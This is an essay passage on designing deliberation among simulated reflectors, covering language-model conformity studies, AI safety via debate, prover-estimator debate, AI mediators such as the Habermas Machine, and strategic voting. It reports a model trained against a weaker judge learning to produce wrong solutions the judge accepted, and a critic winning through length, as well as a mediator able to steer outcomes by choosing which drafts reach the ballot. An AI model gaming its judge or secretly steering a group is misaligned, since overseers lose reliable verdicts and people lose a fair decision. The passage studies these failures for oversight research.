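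Small groups would still help against Ines, who needs two votes from Z. If the designer puts one member of Z in each of four groups of five, she can mislead only one of those members before the groups report back. The other groups may have noticed what happens to the wild places after a century, and their reports would expose the gap in hers.

However, the designer has to be careful about how the groups' conclusions are pooled. Bad luck or a biased organizer could put three members of X in each of three groups. If each group then decided by majority and cast a single vote, X's nine members could win three votes out of four for option a, although 11 of the 20 reflectors think it worthless. Even the most balanced division leaves one group with three members of X. The groups should therefore send the whole body their proposals, reasons and disagreements, and count votes later. The design has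 failed if the groups' conclusions closely follow the number of X members in each.

Groups can also be too small. Goel and Lee studied a process in which each participant starts with one token and small groups repeatedly choose a representative to receive their tokens, until one person holds them all. They proved that groups of three, deciding by majority, can come very close to the opinion with the smallest total distance from everyone's, even if members act strategically. Groups of two can't, because treating both people fairly gives an extremist half the influence. A group with one member from each bloc would choose m as soon as its members knew of it, since two of the three prefer m to each of the other options. But Goel and Lee assume that opinions fit a particular geometric structure and never change, so their proof covers how groups pool opinions, not how members persuade each other.

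### Pressure to agree among language models

Solomon Asch found in 1951 that people sometimes give an answer they can see is wrong because everyone else has given it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that this happened in about 32% of the critical trials in his experiments. Researchers have since run similar tests on language models. These tests are relevant here because they can measure both the harm of giving way to the group and the harm of refusing to.

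In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) gave 23 models three sets of questions. Each model answered alone, then again after seeing what several other models had supposedly answered. When four peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on a broad multiple-choice test, 54.8% on hard science questions and 71.0% on questions of factual recall. Some of those correct answers had been lucky guesses. But models facing four wrong peers also gave up about a seventh of the multiple-choice answers they had kept against one.

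One correct dissenter among the peers lowered the rate on the multiple-choice test to 15.3%. Hussain and Nielbo attribute this to what the dissenter said rather than to the break in unanimity, so appointing someone to disagree for the sake of it may not help. Peers who claimed to be certain were less persuasive than peers who only stated their answer. Peers who added a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive, even though the reason supported a wrong answer.

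Hussain and Nielbo then tried to make the models harder to mislead. They measured how often a model kept a correct answer when its peers were wrong (resistance) and how often it corrected a wrong answer when its peers were right (receptivity). Every method that demanded an immediate answer and significantly raised resistance also lowered receptivity. On the multiple-choice test, the strongest method from earlier research raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. Letting models reason step by step before answering raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 in subjects where they could reliably work out the answer. On the science and recall questions, reasoning involved the same trade-off as the other methods.

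A reflector can check Ines's claims about forests against records, but it is much harder to check whether a wild place has value that doesn't depend on anyone enjoying it. If the pattern holds for such questions, a rule telling reflectors to be stubborn will protect them from bad arguments partly by making them resist good ones too.

Pressure can also work gradually. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested conformed, mainly when the group's answer was close to their own. Distant answers had a negligible effect, and ten peers often had no more influence than five. A few agents might therefore lead a model a long way by suggesting a series of small, plausible steps. If the reflectors talk for centuries, a manipulator would have plenty of time to do this to them.

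Agreement in public may also hide disagreement. According to *Silent Dissent* (2026), models that yield to a majority can still represent their original premise internally. Models yielded between 8% and 90% of the time, and the one that yielded most retained a much fainter trace of its original premise. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the simulated agents in each group privately opposed a policy, and conformity stayed between 55% and 65% in groups of 10 to 40. The agents were told to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so the experiment doesn't measure how often they would conform unprompted. It does show that a group can badly misjudge its own opinion when its members think they ought to fit in.

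### Thinking alone first, with sealed statements

If the reflectors think alone before they meet, the group gets the benefits of independence without giving up discussion. Each reflector writes down what they believe, what they value, which option they prefer and why. The designer seals the statements and opens them all at once. Xu and colleagues found that language models could gain an advantage from their place in the speaking order. Sealed statements remove much of that advantage, because everyone has recorded a view before anyone speaks. The statements also help guard against large changes of view that build up unnoticed through small ones. A member of Z who has shifted slightly in each of 500 conversations can compare her present view with her sealed statement and ask which reasons account for the whole change.

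If reflectors are separated for too long, they might become hostile to each other or develop ideas that nobody else can follow. One remedy Christiano mentioned for the hostility is for people to share details of their history when they meet. The design has failed if every reflector leaves the meeting with exactly the view they sealed, or if everyone adopts one person's view and can't explain why. A short period alone, followed by discussion and another period alone, seems safer than a single very long separation.

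Sealing doesn't guarantee that the first statements are independent. Lorenz and colleagues noticed that first estimates seemed to vary less when students knew others would see them, and suggested that people might feel uneasy about publishing an unusual answer. (A reflector might also exaggerate an opening position to pull the others toward it.) Anonymity should reduce the unease. It is standard in the Delphi method, in which experts answer private questionnaires over several rounds and receive a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

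Anonymity has a drawback too, because it hides what the earlier disclosure check was meant to reveal. If Z's members don't know that a speech praising option a comes from X, they have less reason to ask what it omits. Nine anonymous members of X repeating one argument could also be mistaken for widespread agreement. The designer can deal with the repetition by listing each distinct argument once, without saying how many people made it. Names could stay hidden for the first exchange and become public later, when the reflectors need to question one another.

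### Who gets to speak

Equal permission to speak doesn't mean that people speak equally. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker studied this in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), using groups of five that included from zero to five women. Each group had to choose the most just principle for redistributing the money its members would later earn. The researchers randomly assigned each group's gender composition and whether it would decide by majority or unanimously.

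In most of the groups, women spoke for less than 75% as long as men. This gap disappeared when there were few women and the group had to be unanimous, and also when there were many women and the majority decided. Karpowitz and colleagues suggest that nobody can be overlooked under unanimity because every vote can decide the outcome. They expected the rule to encourage men in the minority too, which would widen the gap in groups made up mostly of women. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant looked more closely at the conversations and found that when women were few and the majority decided, interruptions tended to go against them, and both they and others came to see them as less influential.

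This experiment is closer to the reflectors' task than guessing the height of a tower, because it concerned justice and the participants had something at stake. It suggests that a voting rule affects the discussion before anyone votes. Z has only four members, and they may say less if they expect the others to outvote them, even if one of them has thought of m. Requiring unanimity for the final choice would create other problems, but the designer could require it for something smaller, such as a list of the arguments on each side. This would give Z's members a reason to speak and the others a reason to listen.

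Fixed turns also help, but equal time for each person would give X 45% of the time and Z only 20%. Equal time for each bloc would be fairer to Z, although it would reward people for splitting into more blocs. Simulated reflectors can avoid some of this competition by writing, because everyone can write as much as they like, but the readers' attention is then what's limited. A designer could vary the order of the statements from reader to reader and require a reply to every distinct argument before anyone repeats themselves.

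### Questions without an answer key

Evidence about people should apply best to reflectors when it concerns problems that more time and information wouldn't fix. The groups Navajas and colleagues studied had a minute to talk. Reflectors can consult a full record of their discussion, trace each opinion to its source, and avoid B and C's mistake of counting the same opinion twice. But someone who finds it awkward to be the only dissenter may still find it awkward after a thousand years. So we can't infer much about reflectors from the size of the effects in these experiments, but the direction of the effects is a reasonable warning.

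The language models' behaviour is weaker evidence of how reflectors would behave if the reflectors are faithful simulations of people. In most of Hussain and Nielbo's conditions, the models had to answer immediately, which reflectors would never have to do. Models and people can also react differently to the same procedure, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests. Tests on language models are probably most useful for finding flaws in a protocol before someone tries it on better simulations.

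Questions of value may have no correct answer against which to measure a group. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, devised a measure that doesn't need one. Participants privately rate 20 to 40 statements about an issue and rank a few policies, both before and after deliberating. For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are. The group scores well if pairs agree about the policies about as much as they agree about the statements, so it can score well without reaching consensus.

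One of Niemeyer and colleagues' cases was a 12-person citizens' jury on the future of a road through Australia's Daintree rainforest. Before deliberating, the members agreed fairly well about the considerations, but their policy preferences didn't reflect that agreement. The researchers blame misleading claims from both sides of the public debate. The jury's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49; random answers would score near 0. Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums studied.

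The largest gains came when participants began by building trust and working out their own rules for discussion. Without this preparation, giving a forum direct influence over policy could make its reasoning worse on complex issues. This is discouraging for reflectors, who would have more direct influence than any citizens' jury and a harder question to answer. It is also a good reason to let them spend time on norms before they discuss any of the options.

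A group can still score high after someone has manipulated it. The two members of Z whom Ines misled have reasons that fit their new preference, so a designer would still need the fully informed copies to catch her. The measure is better at detecting conformity in which someone changes their vote but keeps their old reasons.

### When to stop

A discussion needs a stopping rule that no reflector can exploit. Stopping as soon as everyone agrees rewards stubbornness, and the DeGroot model shows how quickly people can agree on one person's mistake. Stopping when opinions no longer change is somewhat better. In Becker and colleagues' networks, 19% of the answers that fitted their model were unchanged in the first revision and 35% in the second, so people may stop revising without reaching consensus. But they may also stop because they are tired or entrenched, or because nobody has thought of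 m yet.

A deadline that everyone knows in advance prevents endless delay, but it gives Ines a reason to save her speech for the last hour, when nobody has time to answer it. The designer can prevent this by setting an earlier deadline for new claims and leaving a long period for replies. That period restarts if a reply reveals a fact or option the group has never considered, but not if it only repeats an old argument. The number of restarts also needs a limit, because otherwise someone who likes the current situation could delay the decision forever by raising small new points.

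After the discussion, each reflector should spend time alone again and write a sealed final statement, so that nobody has to change sides in front of the others. If many reflectors privately reject what they accepted in public, the designer should reopen the discussion before counting votes, starting with the reasons those reflectors had kept to themselves.

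## Structured debate and neutral mediators

Ines succeeded because nobody had the job of asking what she had left out, but a designer can assign that job. In an adversarial debate, a second speaker attacks the first speaker's claims, and a judge decides between them. In a mediated discussion, a neutral party collects everyone's views, drafts a statement, and revises it in response to criticism. Either format gives one person, the judge or the mediator, a lot of power, which matters when the group is trying to prevent domination.

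### Debate before a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The procedure has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
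5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries only to win.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can't add anything that would change the judge's mind. The judge may never hear about Bali's beaches, because the debate follows a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, the outcome of that line is evidence about the whole tree. Alice can't switch to Hawaii partway through, because a debater who abandons an answer loses.

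All of this depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regard that as an empirical question, but they give a mathematical reason for hope. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't count them all but can check whether any one number is prime. Alice also has to state how many primes are in the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too, and Bob picks that half. After about 30 halvings, they reach a single number that the judge can check. More generally, a long enough debate lets a judge with modest computing power settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE, if both debaters play perfectly.

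They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the lying program didn't have to commit to a particular false digit beforehand, which is a small point in favour of sealed opening statements.

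Suppose Ines debates Oren, a member of Z who has read the full description of option a. His first reply is that people will clear every one of the wild places after a century, which defeats her case. But her case would survive in versions of debate that make the debaters focus on one disputed claim at a time, because every claim she made is true and Oren would have nothing to dispute. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe meeting this problem in debates between people. Their solution was to let a debater move the dispute to the question of whose answer looks better given everything both sides have said.

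Another of their rules suits simulated reflectors unusually well. To stop a debater from using a vague word and choosing its meaning later, they save a copy of the debater at the moment of speaking. The opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. With human debaters the copy has to be imagined, but a designer could actually make one of Ines.

### Arguments too long to check

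Barnes and Christiano also found a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error somewhere, though neither side knows where. In their recipe, the debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it's wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats.

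For example, suppose Ines admits that people will clear the thousand wild places but claims that all of them will recover. She gives a separate argument for each place. She and Oren both know from experience that about three in a thousand such arguments fail, but they don't know which ones. A judge who checks ten places at random has about a 3% chance of finding a bad argument. Oren can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a liar could make the same complaint about a sound argument.

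*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the mistake. Ines, the "prover", splits her claim into subclaims, and Oren, the "estimator", gives each one a probability of being true. Ines must then choose a subclaim and argue that Oren's probability for it is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach something the judge can check. Oren can give each of the thousand subclaims a probability of 99.7%. If errors in them are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 5%, so Ines's conclusion looks very doubtful. She can't beat him because she doesn't know which subclaims he is wrong about.

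The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing effort than the prover uses. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. If all thousand places really would recover, Oren's 99.7% would be only 0.3 points too low each time, which is too little for Ines to win on, and the protocol would reject a true conclusion. (A 2026 revision corrected an error in the original main theorem, which came from the way the first version defined stability.)

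Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because they would rather a good argument from an AI fail than a bad one succeed. That preference makes less sense for reflectors, because rejecting a delicate but correct argument for m helps a or b, and so isn't a cautious choice.

There are also doubts about how much the protocol achieves. Beth Barnes, commenting on the post that announced the work, Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models to play the two roles on questions about long passages. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou think the cause is a mismatch between the game's incentives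 and what training finds, not merely a lack of scale. But their players had only about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the judge was a much stronger model, whereas the protocol is meant for judges weaker than the players. Reflectors could at least understand the rules and choose to follow them.

### Does debate help judges?

In early successes such as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges had limited access to the text the debaters were quoting, so debate may have helped mainly by bringing out evidence. Ines's listeners are in much the same position as those judges, but reflectors who have read everything are not. Two newer experiments tested people who already had opinions, and compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer that may be wrong.

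Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease after three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, now an old language model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a larger experiment, with 507 people across all its conditions. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and by design about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

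| Experiment | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The most relevant result for Ines comes from Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, where judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when a lone adviser argued for the wrong one. An opponent is therefore valuable. But debate's advantage over consultancy was large only for judges with mainstream views. For sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Longer debates might do better, but neither experiment tested debates nearly as long as reflectors could have.

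Using several judges helped more. In the larger experiment, combining people's separate verdicts and giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). It seems better to combine separate verdicts than to ask judges to agree.

AI judges gave mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall may be chance. In panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's answer 16.5% of the time when they were right, but only 8.6% of the time when they were wrong. In panels of different models, they switched 11.1% of the time when they were right and 27.8% of the time when they were wrong. Variety among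 the judges apparently made the right answer more persuasive.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic problems, and let the critic agree with an answer instead of forcing it to object. Debate outperformed consultancy in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points rather than just summarizing them. A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but if the explanation holds, debate may do little for reflectors of equal ability, since a critic who is no better informed than the judge may have little to add. Reflectors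 could create an advantage by each spending a long time on a different subject and acting as critic when it comes up.

Debaters may also get better at beating the judge without getting better at finding the truth. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker judge model as the reward. Trained alone, the solver learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When it was trained with a critic that won whenever the solver lost, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. But this worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

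Reflectors who argue for centuries will also learn what works on a particular judge. Word limits would help, but as Kenton and colleagues admit, they prevent a critic from making subtle points, and a long reflection is supposed to produce such points. A designer of simulated reflectors could instead use a fresh copy of the judge for each debate, so that long exposure to the same speakers doesn't create new weaknesses in the judge. The debaters would still remember what worked on earlier copies.

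### Judging when everyone is a party

The judge in Irving and colleagues' scheme is supposed to care only about which debater is right, but all 20 reflectors care which option wins. If a member of Z judges a debate between a and b, b starts with an advantage because it is worth 0.4 to her and a is worth nothing. Letting the debaters propose any answer doesn't help, because a debater then wins by proposing the judge's favourite. The favourite is a for members of X, b for members of Y and c for members of Z, so m loses whichever reflector judges.

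If the designer brings in an outsider, the outsider's values will influence the result more than any reflector's. A jury of copies of one reflector has the same partiality as the original, and its members will tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 among the errors of AI judges copied from one model. At a correlation of 0.7, nine judges are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Mixing model families did not make the judges' errors independent either.

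It would be better for all 20 reflectors to judge separately. If each prefers whichever answer is worth more to them, m beats a by 11 to 9, b by 13 to 7 and c by 16 to 4. A debater who opens with a will then lose to one who answers with m, so both have a reason to look for m. This works only if debaters can choose their own answers. Debaters assigned to defend a and b, as in most of the experiments with human judges, would have no reason to mention m. A debater who thought of m halfway through would also lose by proposing it under the rule that stopped Alice from switching to Hawaii. The group should therefore open a new debate whenever anyone has a new answer.

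Disputes about ultimate values are harder. X and Z might trace theirs to whether a wild place matters if nobody ever sees it, and find that they disagree. Irving and colleagues recognized that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They wondered whether an argument could move people away from mistaken moral feelings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists systematic human error as a major problem for the correctness of debate, and a moral bias that all 20 reflectors shared would be an error of this kind.

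Rewarding the better-made argument could favor the less sincere speaker. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested language models on subjective questions. Despite the title, an AI judge that compared arguments in pairs rated those that models made against their prior beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

Debate can still clear up moral disagreements that rest on mistakes about facts or reasoning. When neither evidence nor argument can resolve a disagreement, the reflectors should record it without declaring a winner. A mediator can then help them look for something that both sides could live with.

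### A mediator that drafts statements

The best-tested AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. Its developers, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of the ideal speech situation. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports tests with 5,734 people in the UK, who usually worked in groups of five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

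Each participant writes a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show the participants. They rank those drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winner. The system then drafts revised statements, which the participants also rank. They then choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

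In 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. This isn't strong evidence that the machine mediates better than a skilled person, because the human mediators were amateurs (though paid a bonus for winning) and their statements didn't go through a round of criticism. There is better evidence that the criticism round helps. In the three main sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. In a separate test, they ranked revisions that used their criticisms above new drafts that didn't, so they weren't just favouring the latest statement.

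Groups also became less divided. The gap between the percentages of members on each side of an issue grew by about eight points on average, while it didn't change among people who only read and rated each other's opinions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. But the issues had no right answers, so nobody can tell whether the groups' views improved. The machine also doesn't check facts, so if Ines submitted her description of option a as her opinion, the group statement might well repeat it.

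A small bloc like Z has some reason to welcome this process. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticism round.

Critics object to the goal more than to the results. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which doesn't make consensus the purpose of deliberation. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing the training data, target and voting method already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic discussion, which private exchanges with a machine may not do. In response to the worry about consensus, Tessler and colleagues argue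 that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, so people can endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement that remains. Such a statement would be very useful to reflectors before a vote.

Later work mostly concerns larger groups. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that seeking approval from thousands of people may produce short, bland statements. They suggest mediating at tables of ten, then among clusters of tables, so that participants can inspect the statement at each level. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate for people because people's attention is limited. A group of twenty reflectors with centuries to deliberate doesn't need either remedy.

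### Could a mediator choose the outcome?

Nobody's opening statement mentions option m. A mediator that only blends what people have written will offer mixtures of a, b and c. One that also considers their reasons could do better, because X's and Y's private statements may reveal what each bloc could give up, and the criticisms of early drafts give more clues. Someone still has to think of m, since ranking can't select a statement that isn't on the ballot.

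This gives the mediator great power. The Habermas Machine can use the Schulze method, a form of ranked election in which a draft that beats every other draft head to head always wins. Suppose each draft describes one option accurately and all 20 reflectors rank the drafts honestly:

| Drafts on the ballot | Winner | Head-to-head results |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | b | 11–9 over a |
| a, b and c | c | 11–9 over a, 13–7 over b |
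| a, b, c and m | m | 11–9 over a, 13–7 over b, 16–4 over c |

The mediator can make b, c or m win by choosing which drafts to include, without writing anything false or miscounting votes. If it secretly favours Z, it only has to leave out m.

Vague wording gives the mediator another way to influence the result. Members of X and Z might all approve a promise to "protect wild places as fully as possible" if X takes it to mean a and Z takes it to mean c, and discover their disagreement only when the AI acts on it. To catch this earlier, the designer can ask each reflector to write down what they expect the AI to do under the statement, and compare the answers.

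Tessler and colleagues looked for bias and found no evidence that groups moved toward the side that the machine's drafts favoured. That is reassuring about accidental bias in a system trained to win approval, but they didn't test a mediator that was trying to steer people. The follow-up paper acknowledges that the original system had no mechanism for making its drafts diverse beyond avoiding exact duplicates. It also warns that predicted rankings may be less accurate for people who express themselves unusually, and recommends letting participants see and correct the predictions. Reflectors can avoid the predictions by reading and ranking every draft themselves.

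The most important protection is to let any reflector put a draft on the ballot without the mediator's permission or edits. A member of Y who thinks of m can then propose it even if the mediator never would. The designer can also give the same opinions to several mediators working separately and put all their drafts on one ballot. If each mediator's drafts alone would have produced a different winner, the reflectors will know that the choice of a single mediator would have decided the outcome.

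## Getting honest statements before a decision is taken

A mediator has only the reflectors' statements to work with, and those statements depend partly on how the group will make its final decision. Reflectors who know the voting rule can work out when a statement would change the result, and adjust what they say to get the result they want. This can happen even if they all want the same thing.

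### A vote that matters only when the others agree

Suppose three reflectors are deciding whether to adopt a plan, and the plan passes only if all three vote for it. Adopting it is right if the wild places will recover after people clear them, and wrong if they won't. All three want only to choose correctly, and they think wrongly adopting the plan is as bad as wrongly rejecting it. At first, adopting has a 50% chance of being right. Each reflector then studies the question alone and reaches a private finding, "adopt" or "reject", which is correct 70% of the time. They vote without talking.

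One of them, Mara, has found "reject". The plan fails if either of the others votes against it, so her vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the result, only if both vote to adopt. If they vote as they found, there are then two findings for the plan and one against. One on each side cancel out, leaving one in favour, so adopting is right with probability 0.7. Mara should therefore vote for the plan, and nobody learns of her evidence against it.

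The others can reason in the same way, but they can't all ignore their "reject" findings. If the other two were certain to vote for the plan, Mara would learn nothing from their votes and should go by her own finding. If all three follow the same strategy, the equilibrium here is for a reflector who has found "reject" to vote for the plan about 31% of the time. At that rate, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

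| How they decide | Adopt a bad plan | Reject a good plan | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reflector alone | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Unanimity, all vote as they found | 3% | 66% | 34% |
| Unanimity, all vote strategically | 14% | 50% | 32% |
| All findings pooled, majority followed | 22% | 22% | 22% |

Three reflectors who vote strategically under unanimity do slightly worse than one of them would do alone.

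*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who have private impressions of the evidence and vote strategically without discussion. It shows that requiring a unanimous verdict can make it likely both that innocent defendants are convicted and that guilty ones are acquitted, although many people think unanimity protects the innocent and only lets more of the guilty go. A larger jury can even be more likely to convict an innocent person. The same happens to the reflectors. With 20 of them instead of three, the chance of adopting a bad plan rises from 14% to about 22%, and they still reject a good plan 47% of the time. If they pooled their findings and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 3% of the time. The larger group does badly because Mara's vote now matters only if the 19 others have voted to adopt, which makes her own finding look unimportant.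 In equilibrium, reflectors with a "reject" finding vote for the plan 89% of the time.

### Asking for the evidence first

An obvious remedy is to let the reflectors tell each other what they found before they vote. Coughlan replied to the unanimity result along these lines in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997, published in a journal in 2000). In his model, jurors hold a nonbinding straw poll, see the totals, and then cast their real votes.

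The poll works because it changes when Mara's statement matters. If the other two both report "adopt" or both report "reject", they form a majority whatever she says. Her report affects the result only when they are split. Her "reject" finding then makes it two against one, so rejecting the plan is right with probability 0.7 and she should report her finding truthfully. Once the findings are public, all three agree about what to do, so requiring unanimity does no harm because nobody wants to block the result.

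Coughlan also considered mistrials. Suppose a plan needs three votes to pass and three to be rejected, and a split sends the question back for another attempt. Mara's vote is now pivotal in a second case, when both of the others vote to reject. A false vote for the plan would block a rejection that is 93% likely to be right. With the numbers used here, this makes honest voting best for Mara, however accurate the next attempt would be. Reflectors have time for repeated attempts, so this remedy suits them better than it suits a court.

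Both remedies work only under certain conditions. *Committee decisions* establishes the straw poll result only for committees that are "sufficiently homogeneous" in their preferences and beliefs. The 20 reflectors are not very similar, and a small change to the example shows why this matters.

Suppose Mara's two colleagues think that adopting a bad plan is nine times as bad as missing a good one, so they want to be at least 90% sure before they adopt. Mara still wants the plan whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Three "adopt" findings would make the plan 93% likely to be right, so everyone would want to adopt it. If one of the three findings were "reject" instead, the plan would be 70% likely to be right, and only Mara would want to adopt it.

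Mara has found "reject". Her report can change the result only if both of her colleagues have found "adopt", and in that case she would like the plan to pass. So she reports "adopt". Her colleagues can predict this and will ignore her report. But their own findings can never make them more than 84% sure, so without her report they always turn the plan down, even when all three have found "adopt" and would want the plan if they could believe each other.

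Sealing the statements, as the designer did with the reflectors' first opinions, doesn't help here. It stops Mara from adapting her report to what the others have said, but she can work out when her report matters without hearing them.

### Why unanimity makes exaggeration safe

In practice, Mara may not know how cautious her colleagues are. David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen found in 2006 that when a committee must be unanimous, complete honesty in discussion is an equilibrium only if everyone knows that all the members have identical preferences. Under majority rule, uncertainty about other members' preferences can make honesty possible.

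The difference comes from what a speaker can do after the discussion. Under unanimity, Mara can exaggerate the evidence for the plan at no risk. If her exaggeration brings the others round and she still wants the plan after hearing them, she gets it. If what they say changes her mind, she votes against it and it fails. Exaggerating can only add to her choices. Under majority rule, she might talk the others into a plan that she no longer wants and can't stop. If she also doesn't know whether they are more or less cautious than she is, she can't tell which way to exaggerate, and the truth may be her best choice. (A majority rule that also gives someone a veto lets the holder of the veto exaggerate just as safely.)

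This complicates the earlier evidence that unanimity encourages outnumbered people to speak. Karpowitz and colleagues measured how long people talked, but a member of Z who talks more may also exaggerate more. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". Requiring unanimity only for a list of arguments, as suggested earlier, avoids most of the difficulty because the list doesn't decide anything.

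Majority rule doesn't guarantee honesty either. In *Deliberation and Voting*, Odora considers voters who agree about the right choice in some circumstances and disagree for ideological reasons in others. With enough such voters, truthful communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule. Twenty reflectors may be too few for the theorem to apply, but they are very much like the voters it describes, because they share some aims and differ on others.

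### Whether the voting rule still matters after a discussion

If discussion lets people coordinate, the exact number of votes needed might stop mattering. Gerardi and Yariv (2007) proved in *Deliberative Voting* that, across a broad range of settings, all voting rules that don't require unanimity have the same set of possible equilibrium outcomes when people can talk before voting.

The proof relies on everyone voting the same way. Suppose that 20 people talk, use an agreed method to get from their statements to an option, and then all vote for that option. If the rule requires 11, 14 or 19 votes, one person who votes the other way changes nothing, so nobody has a reason to do so. People can therefore reach the same outcomes by talking under any of these rules. The argument fails if the rule requires all 20 votes, because then a single person can block the result.

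This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the theorem compares all the outcomes that could occur under each rule and doesn't show which one a group will reach. It also allows some very odd behaviour. Suppose all 20 reflectors vote for option a, which is worth nothing to Y or Z. Under majority rule this is an equilibrium, since no single member of Y or Z can stop a from winning. But the 11 members of Y and Z could easily agree to vote for something else.

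Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*, rule such cases out with a stricter test, which requires that no group of voters could gain by changing their votes together. They study votes between two options in which some people have fixed opinions and others would choose differently depending on the facts. The voters can't discuss their evidence. As long as the people with fixed opinions can't decide the vote on their own, any pattern of voting that passes the test almost always leads a large group to the option most would choose if they knew the facts. Voting according to one's evidence sometimes fails to do this, because the evidence may be slanted. In their example, everyone is more likely than not to hear that a virus is dangerous, even when it isn't.

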